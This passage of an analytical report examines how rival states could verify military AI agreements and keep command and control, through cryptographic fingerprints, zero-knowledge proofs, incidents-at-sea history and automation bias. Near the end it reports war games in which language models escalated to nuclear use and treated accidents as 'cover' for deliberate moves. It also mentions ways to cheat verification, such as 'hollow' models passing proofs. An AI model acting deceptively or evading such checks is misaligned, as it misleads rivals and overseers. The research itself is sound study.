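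The owner would run the boat's software, together with a long random number, through a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody should be able to find a second file with the same one. The owner would give the fingerprint to its rival before the boat goes to sea. The random number stops the rival from guessing likely versions of the software and testing them against the fingerprint. After an incident, the owner would give the software and the number to agreed investigators, who would repeat the calculation and compare the result with the fingerprint the rival was given.

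Before an incident, the rival sees only a meaningless string of characters. Afterwards, if the owner's file matches this fingerprint, the rival knows that the owner did not rewrite the file to suit its story. Investigators could also feed the boat's recorded sensor data into the software and see whether it fired again. But the match does not prove that this file was on the boat. A cheating state could deposit the fingerprint of a harmless version and install another, or deposit fingerprints of a dozen versions and later reveal whichever looked most innocent. States could make the second method harder by allowing only one current fingerprint for each numbered vessel. Every update would then need a new deposit, which would show the rival how often the software changed.

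*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more developed version of the idea for data centres, in which devices fingerprint all the data entering or leaving. An auditor could later pick some of these fingerprints and require the operator to send the original data to a protected facility for checking. This is meant to make secret work useless, because its results could not leave through the monitored cables without being fingerprinted. The design uses passive splitters in the optical cables and random numbers that both sides help generate, so neither has to trust the other's processors. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

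Replaying an incident may be harder than it sounds. *Sable* (2026) deals with a related difficulty in large language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It reports that one different rounding decision in the arithmetic changes every later token, so a replay on slightly different software can differ from the original output even if that output was reported honestly. The Pacific Northwest paper raises a deeper problem, that a state may be unable to explain why its AI failed or guarantee that it will not fail again. Investigators could confirm that the decision to fire really came from the boat's software, but that might alarm the other government more than it reassures it.

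Trusted hardware could help an inspector check whether the software a state uses is the software it deposited. When a trusted chip starts up, it takes a fingerprint of the program it is loading and signs the fingerprint with a secret key built into the chip. The inspector can compare the signed fingerprint with the deposited one without seeing the program. Baker and colleagues note that some versions of these features are already common, because companies use them to protect their own systems.

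The inspector then has to trust whoever made the chip. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes trusted hardware as fast but dependent on the vendor and on the chip's protected area having no flaws. China would have reason to suspect a back door in an American chip, as would the United States in a Chinese one. A cheat could also try to extract the secret key, or leave the trusted chip in place and connect the weapon to a second, undeclared computer. Physical inspection would still be needed to rule out a second computer.

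### Proving a claim without showing the evidence

Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem when they needed to know something about what was inside a missile but the owner would not let them see the warhead design. The Pacific Northwest paper gives an example from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from outside but had different warhead arrangements. Inspectors used radiation detectors to measure the neutrons from each missile, which let them tell the two apart without opening either.

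Physicists have since devised stricter methods that aim to reveal nothing except whether a warhead is genuine. In one design, the owner secretly preloads the detectors with counts that complement the neutron pattern from a real warhead. When the inspector tests a real warhead, the two patterns add up to a uniform image, but a fake leaves a visible difference. The inspector randomly chooses which detectors to use with each warhead, so the owner cannot prepare a special set for a fake.

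This is a physical example of a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. For AI, the statement might be that a particular sealed model produced a particular answer. The operator translates the model's calculations into a very large set of equations and commits to all the values in them. The inspector then asks random questions that the operator can answer correctly only if the equations hold.

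Random questions work because a false answer matches the true one at very few points. Two different cubic curves, for example, can meet at three points at most. If an operator substitutes a false curve for the true one and the inspector checks one of two billion points at random, the chance that the curves agree there is at most three in two billion. Xia and colleagues describe a common technique that uses such questions to check an enormous sum by repeatedly halving it, so a sum of about a million terms takes only 20 rounds.

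Checking such a proof usually takes seconds or less, but producing it is slow. The table gives examples from Xia and colleagues and from *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which lets an auditor choose the test inputs.

| System | What it proves | Parameters | Cost of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass through the model with 2,048 tokens of text | 13 billion | About 13 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One step of further training | 3 to 13 billion | 2 to 4 minutes |
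| zkLLMPoT | A claimed result on 512 tokens that the auditor chose | 13 billion | 131 seconds |
| Attestable | Generated text | 31 billion | One second per 53 tokens |

Xia and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly, because the systems use different hardware and security levels. Proving a single step of further training takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. The vendor's figure for Attestable implies that it is roughly 20 times faster per token than zkLLM, on a model more than twice as large. Proof times may therefore be falling quickly, although part of the difference could come from the hardware and security levels.

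Proofs that take minutes could be practical for an audit, in which a state proves that its sealed model passed an agreed test, though they are too slow for a weapon that must react in milliseconds. This would improve on publishing test procedures alone, because the rival would learn, without receiving the weights, that the model reached the required score. The best commercial models are much larger than those in the table, but software that has to fit on a drone may be small enough for such proofs.

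A faster proof can mean less secrecy. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that, on a model of 7 billion parameters, its method produced a proof in a few thousandths of a second, while zkLLM took 388 seconds. The method saves time by revealing the values along one path through the network, including the weights. That may suit a customer checking a commercial service, but repeated checks of a military model would reveal more and more of it to a rival. *Sable* can handle a model of about 33 billion parameters, but its main proof also reveals some information about the weights.

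A valid proof can also be about the wrong model. Kimpson and colleagues cite recent work in which a "hollow" model passes zero-knowledge checks with little computation. *Sable* has a related weakness when the weights are secret, because the party that the inspector distrusts calculates the weights' fingerprint. The neutron detectors avoided this problem because they measured the missile itself. A zero-knowledge proof starts from a file that the owner supplies, so the inspector still needs trusted hardware or physical access to link that file to a weapon.

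### What happens if the cryptography fails

Commitments, signed fingerprints and most zero-knowledge proofs are secure only as long as certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve. *NanoZK* (2026), for example, proves a language model's work one layer at a time with a system that relies on the difficulty of calculating discrete logarithms, as does much of today's cryptography. If someone found a fast way to calculate them, a cheat might be able to forge a proof.

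On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards agency NIST, which are designed to resist future quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods, so outsiders cannot tell which verification schemes, if any, the weaknesses affect.

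The damage would depend on what failed. A weakness in a commitment scheme could let a state match a different program to an old fingerprint, so the sealed record would no longer prove anything. A weakness in encryption could expose data that inspectors had promised to protect, including data a rival had copied years earlier. Designers can reduce the danger by making algorithms easy to replace and by fingerprinting old records again with new methods before the old methods fail. Xia and colleagues note that proof systems based on hash functions are "plausibly post-quantum", which refers to resistance to quantum computers. A new mathematical attack that runs on ordinary computers is a separate risk.

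The discovery also creates a political problem, because the companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the details. If the United States now proposed a verification scheme, China could reasonably wonder whether American officials knew how to break it, and could not rule it out. Warhead inspectors could build and test a neutron detector together, but two governments cannot jointly confirm that neither has a secret method of attack. Mixing several kinds of cryptography would help, because a cheat would have to break all of them.

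Whistleblowers, interviews and spies do not depend on this mathematics. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews the simplest measures to introduce. How well these methods work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A secret training run on thousands of chips might need many engineers, any of whom could talk, but a few trusted officers could change the software on a squadron of drones.

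## Why an agreement needs commanders who control their forces

Even a government that is sincere and open to inspection can keep an agreement only if its leaders' orders reach the units concerned, the units obey, accurate reports come back, and the leaders can explain an incident to the other side. Command and control means the people, procedures and communications that make this possible.

### How the chain breaks

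An agreement fails from the start if leaders make promises on behalf of only some of the people who could cause an incident. Pedrozo (2012) points out in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* that an agreement between two navies does not cover civilian patrol vessels or fishing boats, even when they act on a government's instructions.

Orders can also arrive late or not at all. Submarines are especially hard to reach because most radio signals barely penetrate seawater. During the Cuban missile crisis, some of the Soviet submarines near the American blockade carried nuclear torpedoes.

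Even when an order arrives, a captain may have to decide what it means. CNAS gives the example "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", which he may have to interpret within seconds if a foreign destroyer cuts across his bow. The result depends on the captain. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders 2012) reports that a Soviet interpreter privately told American negotiators in the early 1970s that Soviet naval leaders doubted whether some of their young officers had the maturity and ship-handling skills for command.

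Reports become unreliable when the officer who caused a collision writes the first account of it. His government may then publicly defend his account, only for the other side's film to disprove it, which makes the government's next explanation harder to believe. Even a government that knows exactly what happened needs a quick way to tell its rival.

Small failure rates add up. If orders, obedience, reports and explanations each worked 95 percent of the time and failed independently, all four would work at the same time only about 81 percent of the time.

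Incidents can be deadly even when commanders tightly control their forces. From 1945 to 1960, most of the dangerous encounters between American and Soviet forces happened in the air. Redden and Saunders explain that ground controllers constantly directed the pilots, yet by one account more than 200 American airmen died. These incidents were still unlikely to grow into a war, because they involved few aircraft in known places and leaders had time to think. Encounters at sea were more worrying because a collision could draw in other ships before either capital knew about it. By 1970, when over 200 Soviet vessels took part in an exercise called Okean, large numbers of American and Soviet warships could meet far from home.

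### Weapons that must always work and never go off by mistake

Command and control must ensure that nuclear weapons always work when the leader gives the order, because otherwise a rival might think it could attack safely. It must also ensure that they never go off without that order, whether through an accident, a misunderstanding or an officer acting alone.

These demands conflict because most precautions against an unordered launch also make an ordered one more likely to fail. Suppose each launch officer has a 1 percent chance of failing to act on a real order and a 1 percent chance of acting without one. These invented numbers are far too high for any real force, but they show the effect of different rules.

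| Who must act to launch | Ordered launch fails | Unordered launch happens |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 1% | 1% |
| Both of two officers | 2% | 0.01% |
| Either of two officers | 0.01% | 2% |
| Any two of three officers | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Compared with relying on one officer, requiring two to agree nearly eliminates unordered launches but doubles the chance that a real order fails. Letting either officer launch has the opposite effects. Requiring two out of three officers to agree lowers both risks, so reducing one doesn't always increase the other. But the officers must be able to reach one another, and an attack could cut off all three at once, just as one false alarm could mislead them all.

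Electronic locks have a similar drawback. Requiring a code from the capital stops a rogue officer from firing a warhead, but it also stops a loyal one if the capital is destroyed before anyone sends the code. Leaders can put safety first in calm times. In a crisis, a government that fears losing its capital may send out the codes early or let local commanders decide for themselves, which makes its promises about control least reliable when its rival most needs to believe them.

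### The hotline and the 1971 accidents agreement

The 1963 hotline dealt with the last step in the chain, explaining events to the other side. Washington wrote in English and Moscow in Russian, by teleprinter rather than telephone, so each side had an exact text to translate and discuss before it replied.

The United States and the Soviet Union first used the hotline in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and an American carrier sent aircraft towards it. Soviet ships in the area could have mistaken this for the United States joining the war. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were going only to investigate, and Kosygin passed the message to Egypt. If Johnson had not known what his carrier had launched and why, he could not have offered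 this explanation, and the hotline would have been of little use.

In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to maintain safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons. As Darilek notes, each also had to tell the other at once about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained nuclear detonation. The same applied if its missile-warning systems detected unidentified objects and this might create a risk of war. Each side also had to give advance notice of missile launches that would go beyond its own territory in the direction of the other.

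The signatories made a significant concession by including the word "unauthorised", because they were admitting that a nuclear weapon might go off against its own government's wishes. A government in that position now had an agreed way to say so. But the agreement could not ensure that the other side would believe it, since a government that had ordered a single nuclear strike might also call it an accident.

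### Rules for ships and aircraft

On 25 May 1968 a Soviet Tu-16 bomber made several close passes of the American carrier *Essex* in the Norwegian Sea and crashed on another, killing its whole crew. Pedrozo describes the incident as part of nearly a decade of low flying, deliberate bumping and mock attacks. The United States had proposed talks in March 1968, but the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970. Smith writes in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that naval staffs then settled the terms in two nine-day sessions, away from political attention. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on 25 May 1972.

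The main terms, as summarised by the Federation of American Scientists and by Raynova (2016), in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex*, are:

- Manoeuvres: ships must keep clear of each other, avoid disrupting the other navy's formations and not manoeuvre where shipping traffic is heavy. A ship that shadows another must not embarrass or endanger it.
- Simulated attacks: crews must not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, launch objects towards them or shine lights on their bridges. Pilots must not practise attacks on the other side's ships or aircraft, or perform aerobatics over ships.
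- Signals: ships must use international or specially agreed codes to show what they are doing. "IR1", for example, means that a ship is carrying out oceanographic work. Ships must also signal when submarines are exercising nearby.
- Notice: each side should normally give three to five days' warning of any action that could endanger ships or aircraft.
- Complaints: naval attachés in the two capitals exchange information about incidents, and the navies meet every year to review them.

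A protocol of 1973 extended the ban on simulated attacks to civilian ships. Encounters between submerged submarines remained outside the rules.

The ban on simulated attacks mattered most for avoiding war. A crew that sees missile launchers turning towards it may have only seconds to decide whether the attack is real, and the captain may fear losing his ship if he waits. This is the surprise-attack problem on a small scale, and the ban removes one of the most common causes of false alarms.

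The annual meeting let each navy test whether the other's admirals could control their captains. In 1983 the American navy secretary, John Lehman, said that when his officers raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at the next review, "those practices stopped". He added that after the Soviets complained, the Americans had changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, quotes both remarks. If Lehman was right, senior Soviet officers must have approved, or at least tolerated, much of the harassment, because they could end it when they chose.

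The meetings also continued when relations were bad. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the rules six times in eight days around the *Harlan County*, an American ship observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. After two more incidents, the head of the US Navy considered postponing the May review, but a Pentagon legal adviser argued that the review was the proper place to seek redress and that Moscow might treat a delay as a breach. The Americans declined the lavish social programme but attended the review in Moscow, where their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

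### Why incidents fell after 1972

The evidence that the agreement reduced incidents is fairly consistent but imprecise. Pedrozo, citing the retired American admiral Eric McVadon, says incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. *Trust Began With a Lie* (Naval Historical Foundation, 2016) reports a substantial drop over the first decade. In 1985 Lehman said the frequency of incidents was "way down from what it was in the 1960s ...".

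Another count is hard to reconcile with McVadon's. A review of Winkler's book, the Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*, says that he lists over 300 reportable American incidents with the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies since 1972. At McVadon's rate of 40 a year, there would have been about 1,760 by 2016, when the book's account ends. Either incidents continued to fall steeply or the two counts define an incident differently.

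The starting point is also a problem. Redden and Saunders note that incidents fell markedly from late 1968 through 1969, before there was any agreement, partly because American officials had complained. But incidents rose again in 1970, while the decline after 1972 lasted much longer. The number of incidents also depended on how many ships met, which makes the record from the October 1973 war encouraging. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposing sides, and Pedrozo says no serious incidents occurred between them.

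In a 1985 article, *A Quiet Success for Arms Control*, the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones attributed the agreement's success to both navies' interest in avoiding dangerous encounters and to the way professional officers handled complaints, directly and with little publicity. Because neither side had to defend its captains publicly, each could correct them more easily.

Other explanations put less weight on the agreement's design. Redden and Saunders think fear of escalation was probably the strongest motive for signing, and that the better relations of the early 1970s helped. They add that Soviet ships and aircraft had begun spying on American forces around the world, much as the Americans had long done to them, so both sides stood to lose from harassment. Winkler adds two lesser Soviet motives. Moscow had a growing merchant fleet that it could not protect everywhere, and its navy gained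 prestige at home from dealing with the Americans as an equal.

Equal vulnerability and naval prestige are better explanations than good relations for why the agreement lasted, because both outlived détente, whereas relations had collapsed by 1980. They also fit well with Lynn-Jones's account. But these explanations depend on commanders controlling their forces, because an admiral who wants to protect his own spy ships gains nothing from an agreement that his captains ignore.

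The agreement's worst year of the early 1980s was 1983. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that September, the Soviet navy tried to interfere with American and Japanese recovery operations. Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth called this "a very severe challenge to the agreement", and the United States protested through the channel the agreement provided. Both countries kept the agreement. U.S. Navy officials resumed the annual talks after the pandemic prevented a meeting in 2020.

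### Risk reduction centres and missile notices

The hotline was for leaders in an emergency, but governments also needed a channel for routine messages. In the early 1980s Senators Sam Nunn, Henry Jackson and John Warner, who had signed the 1972 agreement as navy secretary, proposed crisis centres that Americans and Soviets would staff together around the clock. The governments agreed to a more modest plan in 1987. According to Darilek, each would run its own Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, one in Washington and one in Moscow, mainly to exchange the notices that other agreements required. They had agreed in 1984 to let the hotline carry faxes.

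A link in regular use has an advantage over one kept for crises, because staff find faults early and learn what a normal message looks like. By the early 2010s the American centre was handling messages for more than a dozen agreements, according to World Politics Review's *Global Insights*. In 2016 President Obama used the connection to tell President Putin that the laws of armed conflict applied to cyberspace. Borghard and Lonergan (2018), in *Confidence Building Measures for the Cyber Domain*, say it is uncertain whether the message had any effect. Russian hackers penetrated a small number of state election systems around that time, but it is not known whether they did so before or after the message.

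The centres also carry advance notice of missile tests, so a warning officer can compare a launch on his screen with a schedule. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) says Russia was still sending these notices after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, but whether it still does is unclear. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, also required notices, and it expired on 5 February 2026. That day, TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications* quoted a Russian military analyst who favoured continuing the exchange. Moscow had earlier offered to observe the treaty's numerical limits for another year, without verification, but the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* says President Trump apparently did not respond before the deadline. The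 end of New START did not in itself end the obligation to send launch notices, because a separate US–Soviet agreement of 1988 also requires them and has no expiry date.

In August 2026 the United States and 40 other countries called for at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile and space launches, including the missile's class, launch area, time window and direction, according to Говорит Москва's *США и ещё 40 стран призвали заранее оповещать о запуске баллистических ракет*. Lenta.ru's *Стала известна реакция России на предложение США сообщать о запусках ракет* (2026) reported that Russia's foreign ministry called the proposal unrealistic and muddled. Moscow also did not consider the appeal addressed to Russia, according to DEITA.RU's *Это не про Россию* (2026). That could mean that Moscow thinks it already gives enough notice, or that it rejects the standard, but neither would confirm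 that Russia still sends launch notices to Washington.

### A false alarm and a system for dead leaders

In September 1983 the Soviet warning system Oko reported that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, had perhaps 20 minutes before they would land. According to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, he reasoned that a real American attack would almost certainly be much larger, because five missiles would do little damage to Soviet nuclear forces and would bring retaliation. He reported a malfunction. The sensors had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds.

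The small number of missiles was strong evidence of a false alarm. Suppose that only 1 percent of real attacks would begin with so few missiles, but that half of all false alarms would show so few. An officer who had thought a real attack and a false alarm equally likely would then put the chance of a real attack at about 2 percent.

Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might have found the error without him. Still, the case suggests that control means more than obedience. An officer who automatically passed on what his screen showed would have sent a false report to people with very little time to check it.

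The Soviet Perimeter system was meant to ensure retaliation if an attack killed the leaders who would order it. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether Moscow ever fully deployed it. Horowitz writes that in most accounts, the system would detect a nuclear attack and try to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that transmitted the order to attack.

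Perimeter could have made a crisis safer, because leaders who are sure that their forces will retaliate even if they die have less reason to fire on a doubtful warning and can wait to see whether anything lands. But the system also treated silence as evidence that the leaders were dead, so it could not have distinguished a successful attack from a false detection that coincided with a communications failure. Once it had handed over authority, there might be nobody left who could call off the forces, explain a mistake or negotiate an end to the war. A rival also could not check from outside whether the system was switched on.

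### Accident or order

After an incident, the other side has to decide whether anyone ordered it. In February 1988, two American warships entered waters in the Black Sea to challenge Moscow's claim to them. The Soviets warned by radio that they had orders to strike, and then two of their warships rammed the American ships. The collision was deliberate, but its purpose and limits were clear, and it did not lead to further fighting. An unexplained collision might have been more dangerous, even if it was an accident.

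A successful agreement can make this problem worse. Suppose two navies have 40 accidental incidents a year and two that someone ordered. A captain who knows only these totals should put the chance that any particular incident was ordered at about 5 percent. If an agreement cuts the accidents to three but the two ordered incidents remain, that chance rises to 40 percent. Incidents are then much rarer, but each one is more alarming, so the navies have a greater need for a channel to explain them.

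A government's explanation of an incident is more believable if the government gives something up to support it or if there was already evidence for it. The government can punish the captain, pay for the damage or hand over the ship's logs. Shoker and colleagues argue that a state that has already disclosed a fault in its military AI will be more credible when it later blames an incident on that fault. Governments can also show that they control their forces before anything goes wrong. Borghard and Lonergan suggest that a state could persuade a rival that it controls its offensive cyber forces by publicly announcing a successful exercise with them.

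Some governments prefer that a rival not know whether a captain is acting recklessly or following orders. This uncertainty helps a government that uses what Schelling called "the threat that leaves something to chance", in which one side takes risks that it may not fully control so that the other will back down.

A government may believe a rival's denial and still not be reassured. Learning that a patrol boat fired without orders may calm it, because that means the rival's leaders do not want a fight. But if a nuclear missile crew fired without orders, the government would wonder how many other crews might do the same.

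## Whether commanders can control forces that use AI

A captain who loses radio contact can still notice that the enemy has stopped shooting, or hear about a ceasefire on a civilian broadcast, but an autonomous drone does only what its software provides for. Armed forces often want a drone to continue its mission without contact, because the enemy will try to jam its radio link and could otherwise defeat it easily. But as CNAS points out, leaders who agree to stop fighting may then be unable to recall such weapons for some time. The fighting could continue after both governments want it to end, as it did at New Orleans, or the truce talks could fail because one side cannot promise to cease fire. The side under attack may make this worse, since its own jamming could block the recall order.

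Limiting how long drones can operate without contact would help commanders carry out a ceasefire. If a navy's drones can hunt for at most 48 hours without contact, leaders who agree to a truce at noon on Monday can promise that all attacks will stop by noon on Wednesday, and warn the other side which waters to avoid until then. A shorter limit would allow a faster ceasefire, but it would let the enemy make the drones harmless sooner by jamming them.

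### Instructions that no longer fit

An autonomous system can work exactly as its designers intended and still do something its commander would have forbidden. The commander has to approve its rules before knowing what situation it will face, and CNAS argues that this limits what leaders can do in a crisis. Suppose a patrol drone is instructed to follow any foreign boat that comes within two kilometres of a base. A boat comes that close, then flees across a disputed border, and the drone follows. A human pilot might have stopped at the border without being told to.

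In this example, nobody has fired a shot, but the other government sees an intrusion. Drones have already been involved in escalatory incidents in the East China Sea, the South China Sea, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz.

In the 2021 CNAS report, Horowitz and Scharre wrote that even the most advanced AI could not understand broad guidance, such as an order to defend a territorial claim without starting a war. That is out of date, because language models can now discuss such an order at length. It is less clear that a model would balance defending the claim against avoiding war as its commander would. War games provide some evidence on this, and on what happens when two sides' systems respond to each other.

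### Systems that react to each other

Suppose two navies program their patrol drones to outnumber a rival's by 50%. One side has four on patrol, so the other sends six, and the first increases its patrol to nine. After three more responses, one side has 32 drones and the other has 21. If each response takes a minute, the buildup takes five minutes. Neither program has malfunctioned, but officers on both sides see a rival massing drones for no apparent reason. CNAS notes that trading algorithms in financial markets have interacted in similarly unexpected ways, and that this can happen even when the algorithms are fairly simple.

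Testing offers little protection against this problem. A navy can run its software against a copy of that software or a guess at the rival's, but not against the rival's real software, which is kept secret.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study from King's College London, shows how misleading a test against a copy could be. Three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. Every turn, both players assessed the crisis, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. They moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nine games could last up to 40 turns, and the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20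 turns.

Three of the games used the same scenario, in which allies were watching for signs of weakness.

| Players | Most extreme action | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 against itself | Announcing that nuclear use was under consideration | 40 |
| GPT-5.2 against Claude | Nuclear attack on a military base in the rival's homeland | 19 |
| Claude against Gemini | Threat to destroy major cities | 16 |

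Each result comes from a single game, so chance may explain part of the difference. Still, anyone who had only seen GPT-5.2 play itself would have expected a long, tense standoff and no nuclear strikes.

### What the war games show about command

Payne's study became known for finding that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 20 of its 21 games (95 percent). No model ever chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. When one side made a nuclear threat or launched a nuclear strike, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

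The 95 percent figure may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons. It counts every action ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike, and Payne ranked a threat to destroy cities above such a strike. A game in which a model made that threat but never fired a nuclear weapon would count as nuclear use.

The rules also encouraged escalation. Each turn, the side that took the more extreme action usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Players read in the scenarios that backing down would look weak or lead to defeat. In one scenario, both players read that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated would face "total annihilation". In Schelling's terms, this prompt removed most of the reason to wait, so a model that struck first was partly responding to the incentives in its prompt.

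The study had no human players under the same rules, so it cannot show that the models were more warlike than people. Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national security experts in a game about a crisis between the United States and China. By his account, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. But none of these games reproduces a real command, with staff who object, officers who ask for confirmation and leaders who would die in the war. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all his findings.

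His results are more useful as a warning about testing. GPT-5.2 reached the level he counts as tactical nuclear use in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. The two groups of games used different scenarios, so the deadline may not fully explain the difference. Even so, a commander should not assume that a model that behaves cautiously in tests without a deadline will do the same under one.

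The games also suggest that a model can understand an order without applying it as a commander would. Near one deadline, GPT-5.2 chose several nuclear strikes and described them as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets". It clearly understood the idea of restraint, but few presidents would consider those strikes restrained.

### Operators who trust the machine too much

Armed forces can keep a person in charge of the final decision, but this helps only if that person notices the machine's mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should raise doubt. People may follow bad advice or fail to act because the machine gave no alert.

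During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in separate accidents, killing three people. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. Standard practice was to leave the system on its automated settings, which made the accidents more likely. The operators' trust in the machine was only one cause, and their organisation had encouraged it.

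Experiments can separate the effect of trust from other causes. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some people a very reliable but imperfect automated aid for a monitoring task, while others worked without one. As Horowitz recounts, the people without the aid did better. Those who had it missed events it did not flag, and followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other indicators that were always right.

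Horowitz and Kahn ran a larger experiment with a military task and 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from a picture whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. When it was attributed to an AI, people with the least background in AI had an estimated 20 percent chance of changing their answer, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most.

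Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. Their evidence is suggestive, but they count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Very few participants knew much about AI, and only 25 answered both quiz questions about it correctly, so the estimate for the most knowledgeable group is less certain.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could see that bad advice was wrong, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the civilians in 9 percent. Those figures include trials in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the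 estimates are 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age and accuracy in practice rounds.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, but this number probably exaggerates their distrust. The 702 civilians had five easier rounds each, and about 45 percent of rounds came with AI advice, which makes roughly 1,580 trials. The analysis covers 1,592, so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. In those trials, a person who kept a correct answer would count as rejecting advice.

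The cadets' results are encouraging for armies that train people to use AI. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that an adviser had been extensively tested, while this made almost no difference to the civilians. But the cadets were volunteers earning a little course credit, not officers in combat. The civilians also took the survey three years before the cadets did, when fewer people had experience with AI.

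More accurate software may increase automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Smaller staffs could add to the problem, because people who have to check far more output are likely to check each item more quickly. Using the Maven Smart System, an American targeting program, 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000.

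### False alarms in a warning system

A very low error rate can still produce regular false alarms if a system makes enough judgements. Suppose a missile-warning system judges 1,000 events a day, such as rocket tests, fires and reflections of sunlight, and mistakes one harmless event in 100,000 for an attack. It would raise about 365 false alarms a century, or nearly four a year. If a real attack came once a century and the system always detected it, only about one alarm in 366 would be real.

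How often a false alarm reached national leaders would depend on the operators. If operators wrongly accepted 8.3 percent of false alarms, the rate at which the cadets accepted bad advice, leaders would receive a false report of an attack about once every three years. At the civilians' rate of 18.2 percent, leaders would receive one about every 18 months. Identifying aircraft in a survey is very different from watching for missiles, so these figures only illustrate how much the operator matters.

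A second sensor could make false reports much rarer. If it wrongly confirmed only one false alarm in 100, the time between false reports at the cadets' rate would grow from about three years to about 330. But this assumes the two sensors make independent mistakes, and sunlight that confuses one satellite may confuse another.

Engineers could check the system's false-alarm rate in peacetime. To be 95 percent confident that the rate was no higher than one in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 harmless events in a row without a false alarm, which would take 300 days at 1,000 events a day. They could not check in the same way whether the system would recognise an attack. Horowitz notes that developers would have to train it on simulated data, because there is no large record of real nuclear attacks. A crisis could also bring unusual exercises and missile movements that the peacetime testing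 had not included.

### What a rival can tell from an incident

If a crewed ship opens fire, the other government has to work out whether the captain had orders. With an autonomous ship, it is also possible that nobody disobeyed and nothing malfunctioned, but the software applied its rules to a situation its commander had never considered.

Payne built uncertainty about intent into his games. Whenever a model chose a nuclear threat or strike, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that an accident would make the action one to three steps more extreme. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one, though it could tell its rival in a public statement. Accidents happened in 86 percent of the games, and twice they escalated a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 to all-out nuclear war.

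Some models treated the confusion as an advantage. Claude wrote that an earlier accident "may actually provide cover" for a deliberate nuclear move. Gemini's plan was to profit from looking more reckless than it was. Human leaders could think the same way. A government could also order an attack and blame the software, and a rival that expected this would be less likely to believe an honest explanation of a malfunction.

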